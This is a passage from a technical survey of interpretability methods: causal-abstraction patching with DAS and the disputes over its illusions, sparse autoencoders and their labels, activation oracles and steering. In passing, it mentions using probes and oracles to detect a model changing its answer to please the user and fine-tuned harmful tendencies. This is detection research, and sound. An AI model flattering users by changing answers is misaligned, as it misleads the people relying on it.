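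Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the earlier task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier work had found that the model passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to search two places for a direction that carries this signal. One was the MLP of layer 8, a small network within the layer that expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it back to 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves many disconnected directions. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

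They measured how much each patch reduced the model's lead for the right name over the repeated one. A reduction of 100 per cent means the average lead is zero.

| Location | Part copied | Reduction in lead (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Everything | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP | DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP | DAS direction without the part that compression ignores | 13.5 | 0.2 |
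| Residual stream | Everything | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give its original answer, but copying one direction of it removed nearly half of that answer's lead. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues deleted the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. They conclude that copying the direction works mainly by activating a dormant pathway, and they expect similar directions in most MLPs between two communicating components. Further tests persuaded them that the direction in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation, and they did not reject DAS altogether.

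### Whether such effects are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary along many directions as the input changes, and they see no reason to expect later layers to use all of these directions. If a patch along a mixed direction controls the output, that is a fact about the network's geometry. The three-neuron network can be seen as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two different ways. They would consider a well-supported case of the effect "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

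Makelov and colleagues partly concede the point for their small example. Rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the suspect direction take over the role of h3, so the division into disconnected, dormant and faithful neurons is artificial there. But they reply that redescribing GPT-2 in the same way would require mixing values from different components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

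Wu and colleagues also argue that Makelov and colleagues' own test would reject h3. The test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. For h3 this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But they don't rescale the vector to length 1, as subspace patching requires. Rescaling it gives an output of exactly 5, so h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap rather than close it. The suspect direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because the output depends on only one direction of this activation. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the small network, though it had a clear effect on the MLP direction in GPT-2.

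Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time, and they took this to mean that the search had failed to find any relevant structure. They also argued that measuring the fall in the right name's lead over the wrong one can exaggerate a small change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead falls by about half and the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half the lead matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. Neither group disputes the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream.

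In a further experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that DAS then needs to learn only "return the source's answer". They recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as for any model with learned parameters.

The dispute is largely about what the patch is meant to explain. A dormant pathway shows what the network can do when its activation is pushed to unusual values, but the non-use objection concerns what the network does with ordinary inputs. In the three-neuron network, h2 is always zero on those inputs, so a pathway through h2 can't explain any of the network's answers to them. A successful patch shows that the later layers respond to the edit, but not that they respond to the same thing in normal operation.

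### Maps powerful enough to fit any algorithm

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) remove the limit by replacing the rotation with an invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map. As with a rotation, they compute φ(*h*) for both inputs, swap some coordinates, apply φ⁻¹ and let the network continue.

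They prove that if φ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
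- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption that different inputs have different activations also underlies Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations contain as much information as the raw sentence. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, prove that the assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores numerical rounding.

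The proof constructs φ like a lookup table. Because the inputs are countable, φ can give their activations new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the whole input. Swapping a coordinate between two runs with different inputs then gives a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can send that combination anywhere, so the proof sends it to an activation from which the network gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself has then identified both inputs and carried out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

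The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps, built from reversible neural networks, on indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. In models with random weights, which can't do the task, the maps reached 100 per cent IIA on unseen test sentences. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the problem occurs in practice even where the theorem doesn't apply. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task, although less closely after the models were trained than before.

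Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of this with rotations. On small random networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search. They took the experiment as a check that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. In light of the later results, it also shows that the size of the search space can affect the score.

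### The memorisation objection returns

This is close to the memorisation objection to probes, except that the map learns an algorithm instead of labels. Sutter and colleagues draw the comparison and add that the debate over how complex a probe should be was never settled. Some of the same remedies apply, including control tasks, which researchers have already used with DAS.

When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low, so the maps had learned something specific to the training names, even though they worked on new sentences that reused those names. In another experiment, on the task of comparing pairs of objects, they tried to align the network with an algorithm that only stores the first object. IIA on the training data stayed at or below 0.55 with 1,280,000 training examples but exceeded 0.99 with only 1,000, as one would expect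 if the map had memorized its training examples.

The complexity of the map also helps distinguish a trained network from a random one, because the trained network needs a simpler map. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even with the initial random weights, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. A linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its IIA improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

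This resembles Voita and Titov's finding that probe accuracy hardly distinguished trained networks from random ones, while the length of the code did. The result supports restricting DAS to linear maps, or reporting IIA across several levels of complexity. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read it as evidence that the trained model represents the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also found that a linear map's IIA is sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may be learning part of the task.

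### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate this excess in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They start with CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark that uses 29 grammatical tasks to compare methods for locating information. It scores a method by how far its patch moves the model towards the source's answer. At every model size in the published results, the median score of DAS is two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. Copying the whole activation also copies the part that DAS patches, so the larger effect of DAS needs explaining.

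Tanyel and Ayvaz use the effect of copying the whole activation, which they call whole-state patching, as a reference. It involves no training, so it can transfer only what the network has computed at that location. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let *w* be the gradient of the output score, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each number of the activation. To first order, meaning that the calculation ignores curvature, whole-state patching changes the score by

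G = *w* · Δ

and patching along a direction *d* of length 1 changes it by

e(*d*) = (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

Take a complete set of directions d₁, …, dₙ at right angles to one another. Their components add up to Δ, so their effects add up to G:

Σᵢ e(dᵢ) = *w* · Σᵢ (dᵢ · Δ) dᵢ = *w* · Δ = G

If one direction has a larger effect than the whole, the others must together push the score back.

The toy network that outputs sign(h1) shows how this happens. Ignoring the noise, let the base activation be (1, 1) and the source (−1, −1), and use h1 as the score. Whole-state patching lowers h1 by 2. Patching along (0.92, 0.38) lowers it by 2.41 and leaves the activation at (−1.41, 0), a point the network never reaches without patching because h1 and h2 are always equal. Patching along the perpendicular direction (−0.38, 0.92) raises h1 by 0.41, and the two effects add up to −2. The direction (0.92, 0.38)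 represents number no better than h1 does. Patching along it has a larger effect because it lies halfway between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction that determines the output.

When *w* and Δ are at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

In the toy network θ is 45 degrees and the ratio is 1.21. In real language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two possible answers. The formula gives a ratio of 3.3 for that angle. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it favors directions that move the output further than the network itself would.

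### Changing only the training objective

To separate the network's contribution from that of the loss, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last activation before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through this activation, so copying all of it reproduces the total effect of replacing the whole input. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS had more than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median for each of the fourteen models was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from the total effect, the median difference from it was 3.0 per cent.

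The network, the data and the starting directions were the same, so the experiment shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the loss. It doesn't prove that the second set of directions represents the variable more faithfully, since a method trained to hit a target can be expected to come close to it. DAS's large lead on CausalGym is therefore weak evidence that it finds better representations than other methods. CausalGym's released code also swapped the base and source positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this, the effect of the linear probe directions on those tasks came close to that of whole-state patching, and the effect of DAS was still larger than both.

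Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess. In indirect object identification with two names, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 models when tested on sentence templates absent from training. Held-out data can reveal that a map has memorised particular names, but a direction that exaggerates the effect for every name will still pass. IIA can also miss the problem because it measures only whether the answer is right. In the toy example, whole-state patching and the exaggerated patch would both have an IIA of 100 per cent.

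Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 locations inside six small models, where the answer can also depend on activations at other positions. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they patched a second part of the sentence as well. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4 per cent of the total effect. When they used the whole-state effect at each location as the target for the squared error, most of DAS's excess effect disappeared here too.

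Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. A learned direction can make a later layer attend more to the patched word, even where copying the word's whole activation would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention at its base-run values, 58 per cent of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its effect.

### Reporting a learned effect beside the whole

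Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report a reference effect from whole-state patching beside every learned effect. The reference is either the effect of patching the whole state at the same location on its own or the effect this adds to a patch on one other part of the sentence, whichever is larger. If the learned effect is larger than the reference, they propose attributing the excess to the training objective. If the reference is not above zero, the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the location. They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed.

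The next table shows the results of the check on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as it classifies the sentiment of a film review that contains "sweet" and "cherished". Each effect is a multiple of the total effect of switching to a review with the opposite sentiment.

| Location | DAS effect | Whole-state reference | DAS effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
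| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

Without the reference, "cherished" at layer 10 would look more important than "sweet" at layer 2, although the network sends far more of the sentiment through "sweet" at that stage. Fixing attention makes no difference at the last activation, because nothing after it uses attention, so the excess there comes from the geometry alone.

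The check guards against assuming that a larger effect means a better-located variable. It also flags the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, since copying the whole MLP activation did not reduce the lead. But the check measures only the size of an effect, not the mechanism behind it. The residual-stream direction also exceeds its reference, although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that it was faithful. In the three-neuron network, the dormant pathway and copying the whole activation both give an output of 5, so the check detects no problem. It would detect one only if the researcher treated h1 and h2 as one component and h3 as a route around it, because copying h1 and h2 in full has no effect.

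A low reference value doesn't prove that the network ignores a location either, because redundant copies at other positions can hide its contribution. Tanyel and Ayvaz's reference accounts for effects that involve one other part of the sentence, but they acknowledge that it misses effects that need three or more parts together.

Neither the reference nor a restriction to linear maps tests whether the researcher chose the right variable. BERT's apparent representation of entailment had perfect IIA, and only a second search showed that it contained separate representations of the two words. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several different algorithms can fit the same network. Researchers can use DAS to compare the algorithms they propose, but not to find variables they haven't thought to include.

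## Sparse autoencoders and verbal descriptions as readers of activations

Probes and DAS both need a researcher to name a property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations alone. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for. Other methods have a language model describe an activation in words. Both approaches can reveal properties that nobody had thought to probe for, but like probes, they read the activation without changing it.

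### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more properties than their activations have dimensions. This is possible if each property has its own direction and only a few are present at once. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature:

*z* = f(W*h* + *b*)

Here f sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the largest. The decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

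*ĥ* = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + *c*

where *c* is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The activation (0.4, −0.8) equals d₁ + d₃, so an ideal encoder would return the strengths (1, 0, 1). Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time, depending on the setting.

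### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can inspect 73,728 features by hand, so language models usually write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages in which a feature was most active and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what the passages had in common. A second copy then received the description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions, which averaged 0.90 for one common SAE design.

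A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, which is the same kind of evidence as a probe's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues therefore place such labels on the associational rung of the causal ladder. Unlike a probe, which is trained to find a direction for a property the researcher has already chosen, an SAE learns its directions first, and a language model then names a property for each one.

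The confounding objection therefore applies to the label. Suppose a feature is active on "boys", "keys" and "officers". The labels "plural nouns" and "nouns ending in s" would both score well on ordinary text, and only words such as "children" and "bus" would separate them. Random passages are also an easy test. The label "European cities" could score close to 1 for a feature that responds only to "Paris", because few random passages mention any European city.

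### Labels from random networks

SAEs have no training labels to randomise, so researchers can't give them a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, but they can randomise the network instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of each. One version replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each word, so that a repeated word got a different vector each time.

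A language model described each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, then judged whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The labels for a random network's features can be accurate, because the network still gives each word a fairly consistent activation and an SAE can find features for individual words. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the network had computed something more abstract. The average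 label score did not reflect this difference. Probes can likewise score well on an untrained network, because the words can still be identified from its activations.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find some of what a network has learned. They cite an earlier study of networks that process chess games, where SAEs did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. They suggest that language differs because each of its concepts, like each of its words, occurs rarely, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A good label score on text therefore can't show that a feature comes from training, but a comparison with a random network might, if the measure is sensitive to more than individual words.

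### Features with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they froze all the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions and activation thresholds. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

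The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. With 160 active features, they explained 79 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent, and in another SAE design their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. But this baseline is less random than it sounds, because its features could still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so a feature that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

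The baseline with fully random directions, which is closer to a control task, explained only 58 per cent of the variation. But when Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best distinguished a concept such as positive sentiment, a classifier using that feature was 70 per cent accurate, the same as with an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Choosing a feature with labelled examples therefore brings back a mild form of the memorisation objection, even though the SAE was trained without labels.

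Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with features that do not match the directions that produced those activations.

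### New combinations of concepts

Probes and SAEs both learn from data in which some concepts regularly occur together. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, study what happens when the combinations change. To illustrate the problem with the small dictionary above, suppose its three directions stand for three concepts, and concepts 1 and 3 each appear in the training data only with concept 2, never with each other. The activations are then (1, 1) and (−0.6, 0.2). The linear probe for concept 1 with the widest margin computes 2h₁ + h₂ and classifies the concept as present when the result is above 1. The results are 3 and −1, so both classifications are correct. If concepts 1 and 3 then occur together, the activation is (0.4, −0.8) and the result is 0, so the probe incorrectly classifies concept 1 as absent.

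A probe that checked only whether h₁ is positive would have been right in all three cases, but nothing in the training data favours it. With many more concepts than dimensions, there may be no linear probe that classifies every combination correctly. The activation can still contain the information, though. In this example, if at most two concepts can occur together and their strengths can't be negative, only concepts 1 and 3 together can produce (0.4, −0.8).

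Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how much this matters for a network with a million concepts, 100 of which are present at a time. A suitable nonlinear method could recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions. These figures are rough because the formulas contain unknown constants, which the researchers set to 1.

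Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared in simulations with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse set of strengths separately for each activation. Each method was trained on some combinations of concepts, then tested on whether a classifier could detect when concept 1 was strongly present in new combinations. When FISTA was given the true directions, the classifier was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the directions also had to be learned, accuracy with FISTA was 92 per cent in simulations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. Classifiers that used SAE features had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations.

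The fault could lie in the SAE's encoder, which may have learned which features usually occur together, or in its dictionary of directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given both answers. In the abstract in the August 2026 conference proceedings, they blame the encoder and report that replacing it with a separate search for each activation substantially improved results, even with the SAE's own directions. In the October version of the paper, they report that this replacement made no meaningful difference and that the SAE's directions were substantially wrong. The later version describes the experiment in more detail, and its conclusion is plausible, since no search can recover the right concepts from the wrong directions. It also weakens the advice in the paper's title, because the method that alternates FISTA with learning the directions also failed to learn them when there were 5,000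 concepts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations also suggest that Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data may have been unusually hard. In the simulations, recovery with known directions became reliable at about 2*k* ln(*m*/*k*) dimensions, where *m* is the number of concepts and *k* the number present. With 20 of 3,200 concepts present, that is about 200 dimensions, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. The TopK design still recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions in their test when all of them were equally common.

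Nobody has yet run the same test on a real language model. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text, so their experiments on Pythia and Gemma cover only familiar combinations.

### Putting activations into words

An SAE's label describes a feature across many passages, whereas a verbaliser is a language model that describes a particular activation. Barez and colleagues explain two early methods. In the first, Patchscopes, the researcher gives the verbaliser a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces its activation at the question mark with the one under study. Because each example in the prompt repeats an item, the verbaliser should repeat whatever the activation stands for. This needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the network under study, the target model. But the inserted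 activation may be unlike anything the verbaliser normally processes at that point, which can distort the answer.

LatentQA, the other method, trains the verbaliser for the task on many sets of activations, questions and answers. For each set, the target model reads an instruction, such as to reply with triumphant hubris, and the researcher stores its activations. The verbaliser receives these activations with a question about how the assistant will reply, and learns to produce the answer.

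In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) train on a wider range of tasks, including classification, questions about hidden instructions, and predicting the words before or after the activation's position. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers questions in ordinary text. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, and the researcher injects the activations at the placeholders.

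An oracle can answer questions for which it had no labelled examples. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle for a Qwen model distinguished singular from plural with 84.1 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent, although this task was not in its training data. However, an oracle that could recover the word "boys" from the activation could itself infer that the word is plural.

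### Whether the verbaliser reads more than the text

Barez and colleagues warn that a verbaliser may reconstruct the target model's input and infer an answer from it, and they cite two studies that found this shortcut. In the first, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Patchscopes and LatentQA on six tasks that earlier work had used to evaluate them. Each task asks for a fact about something in the input, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

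They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave a language model the reconstructed text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over the six tasks for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | What the answering model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 |
| LatentQA | Activations for the whole input | 0.64 |
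| Text only | The original input | 0.64 |
| Reconstruction | Text reconstructed from the activations | 0.64 |

LatentQA did no better on average than a model given only the text, and the activations contained enough of the text to account for LatentQA's score. This doesn't prove that LatentQA reconstructs the input, and on two tasks about athletes it was more accurate than the model given the reconstructed text. But we can't tell from its scores whether it reads anything the target model has added to the input.

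Li and colleagues therefore designed a task that could not be solved from the text alone. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts the verbaliser did not know. When the people's attributes fitted their names, LatentQA identified the country of origin 72 per cent of the time. After Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent. When the attributes were invented too, Patchscopes and LatentQA both scored zero on all six questions.

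The zero scores may overstate the verbalisers' failure, because the activations may have contained little information about the attributes. On a larger version of the data with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was only 18 to 38 per cent accurate.

A reversed test avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues taught the verbaliser, but not the target model, the invented facts, so the activations could not supply the answers. LatentQA still averaged 27 per cent correct, compared with 24 per cent when both models had learned such facts. Lucky guesses among a few possible answers may explain part of both figures, but there was no sign that teaching the target model the facts helped.

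The memorisation objection applies more strongly to verbalisers than to probes, because a probe has to learn its task from the training data, whereas a verbaliser starts with most of a language model's knowledge of the world.

### Same words, different states

The other study, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli and colleagues, 2026), tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. It uses the term "text inversion" for answers that merely recover nearby words. Oracles are especially prone to this because in about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples, the task is to produce the words before or after a position.

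To hold the words constant, Jakkli and colleagues had the target model produce the same neutral phrase after logic and mathematics problems with and without an essential piece of information. The oracle received only the activations for that phrase and had to decide whether information was missing. It classified the complete and incomplete versions the same way in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified what was missing. Without a probe trained on the same activations, however, it is unclear whether they encoded any difference between the two versions.

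They did train a probe for a related test, which was to detect whether a model had changed its answer to please the user. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.77 and the oracle at best 0.60, but the researchers scored the probe on its own training data, which probably inflated its score.

They also looked at reasoning in which the model stops and reconsiders. They altered an earlier step so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, but left unchanged the words whose activations the oracle read. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before those words. Activations carry information about earlier words, so the oracle was getting real information from them, but a person could have found the same information in the transcript.

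An oracle may not need the activations. On politically sensitive subjects that Qwen models avoid, the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It is a copy of Qwen, so its weights already encode the censored facts. In the conference version, Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include tasks that text inversion can't solve and a run without activations.

### What oracles can detect beyond the text

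Some results are harder to explain by text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles can recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning has put into a model and that do not appear in its input. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that such fine-tuning adds a strong, constant signal to the activations, which would make these models unusually easy to read. But in one of their own experiments, they added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations while it ran, so weakly that the text was almost unchanged. A language model that read the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. The signal must have come from the activations rather than the text, though this was only one concept.

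Better training has helped only a little so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text that the target model had written and supplied activations from more layers. They call the gains in capability marginal, although the oracles became easier to use. They also tried to choose training questions that an oracle can't answer by text inversion.

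A failure to name a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. According to the researchers' summary, disabling some of the oracle's own middle and later layers restored the missing answer, so the information had reached the oracle. The failing oracles were usually confident. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that an oracle's plain-text answer gives no sign of how certain it is, whereas a probe outputs a probability.

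In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbaliser without questions and answers. The verbaliser describes an activation, and a second model, trained with it, reconstructs the activation from the description. This discourages vague descriptions, because one that fits every activation wouldn't help reconstruct any of them. But it doesn't rule out text inversion. The input text determines the activation, so a description that repeated the text could allow an excellent reconstruction.

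### What an intervention adds

SAEs answer the memorisation objection in its original form because they train without labels, but whoever labels their features still has to rule out confounds. With verbalisers, memorisation is a greater worry, and the input text is a confound for nearly everything they report. Running a verbaliser without activations, or with activations from a different state but the same words, tests whether it depends on the activations, but not whether the target model uses the information in them. The non-use objection therefore applies to SAEs and verbalisers as much as to probes, and only an intervention on the target model can answer it.

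Such an intervention is easy to set up with an SAE because every feature has a direction dⱼ. Changing a feature's strength from zⱼ to zⱼ′ adds (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ to the activation. Korznikov and colleagues used a test like this, in which a model completes statements about cities. They copied some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how well the intervention changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, which are much like completeness and precision.

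Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the better settings, and SAEs with fully random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Learned directions helped, but random ones did surprisingly well, probably because the test trains a mask to choose which features to copy. As with DAS, part of the success may come from this search. The result shows that the model responds to the combined edit, but it doesn't show that each feature carries the concept in its label.

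A verbal description is harder to test because it doesn't specify a direction along which to edit the activation. If an oracle's output is that the subject is plural, a researcher could use gradient descent to change the activation until the output is "singular", then check whether the model's verb also becomes singular. But as with a nonlinear probe, the edit might change only the oracle's output.

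An SAE feature gives a cleaner test if the researcher fixes the feature and its label before looking at the model's behaviour. This avoids training a mask or choosing among thousands of candidates afterwards, and the label implies a prediction that can fail. If intervening on the feature changes the output as predicted, and random directions of the same size don't have this effect, the model responds to that direction. But the label, like a probe's, could still name something that only correlates with what the direction encodes.

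## Whether probe directions drive behaviour when tested by intervention

A linear probe defines a direction just as an SAE feature does, so the same kind of intervention can test it. The simplest is steering, which adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the amount of it added. If a probe decodes the subject's number from BERT and the later layers use what it decodes, adding the direction for "singular" should make "locks" more probable, and subtracting it should make "lock" more probable. Several recent studies measured decoding and steering in the same model and found that accurate decoding often did not come with effective steering, though not always because the model didn't use the information.

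### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering tests whether the later layers respond when the activation is pushed along *d*. Ablation, which here means projecting *d* out of the activation as INLP does, tests whether the behaviour depends on the component already there. The two tests can give different results. For example, suppose the toy network that outputs sign(h1) is given a plural sentence with the activation (−1, −1), leaving out the noise. Suppose also that the probe's direction is (0.1, 0.995), which lies almost entirely along h2, which doesn't affect the output. Ablating this direction moves h1 only from −1 to −0.89, and the answer is still "lock". But steering with a dose of 12 raises h1 to 0.2, and the answer changes to "locks". That dose is more than five times the natural difference between singular and plural activations along this direction, which is 2.19. A dose of 2.19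 would have raised h1 only to −0.78 and left the answer unchanged.

One remedy is to let the probe set the dose. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, shifts an activation until the probe's output matches the correct value for a changed input. It then checks how closely steering approximates the effect of really changing the input. For a linear probe that predicts *w* · *h* + *b*, reaching a target value *t* means adding

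[(*t* − *w* · *h* − *b*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

The paper calls success on this test steerability. It distinguishes steerability from weak decodability, where a probe works on new data of the same kind, and strong decodability, where the probe still works without retraining after a researcher changes the relevant part of the input. Strong decodability addresses the objection that the probe relies on a confound, but only steerability addresses the objection that the model doesn't use the information the probe finds.

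### Why the best probe direction may steer poorly

Probe directions have a poor record in steering. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared how reliably several methods could get four language models to mention a simple topic. Methods based on the model's output vocabulary did better than probes and SAEs, and asking for the topic in the prompt did better than intervening. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned spurious correlations.

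A probe direction can steer badly even without a spurious correlation. Suppose an activation (h1, h2) equals (*z* + *n*, *n*), where *z* is the subject's grammatical number (+1 or −1) and *n* is an unrelated quantity. On its own, h1 is a noisy guide to *z*, but a probe that computes h1 − h2 recovers *z* exactly. The probe uses h2 only to cancel *n*, since h2 alone has no information about *z*.

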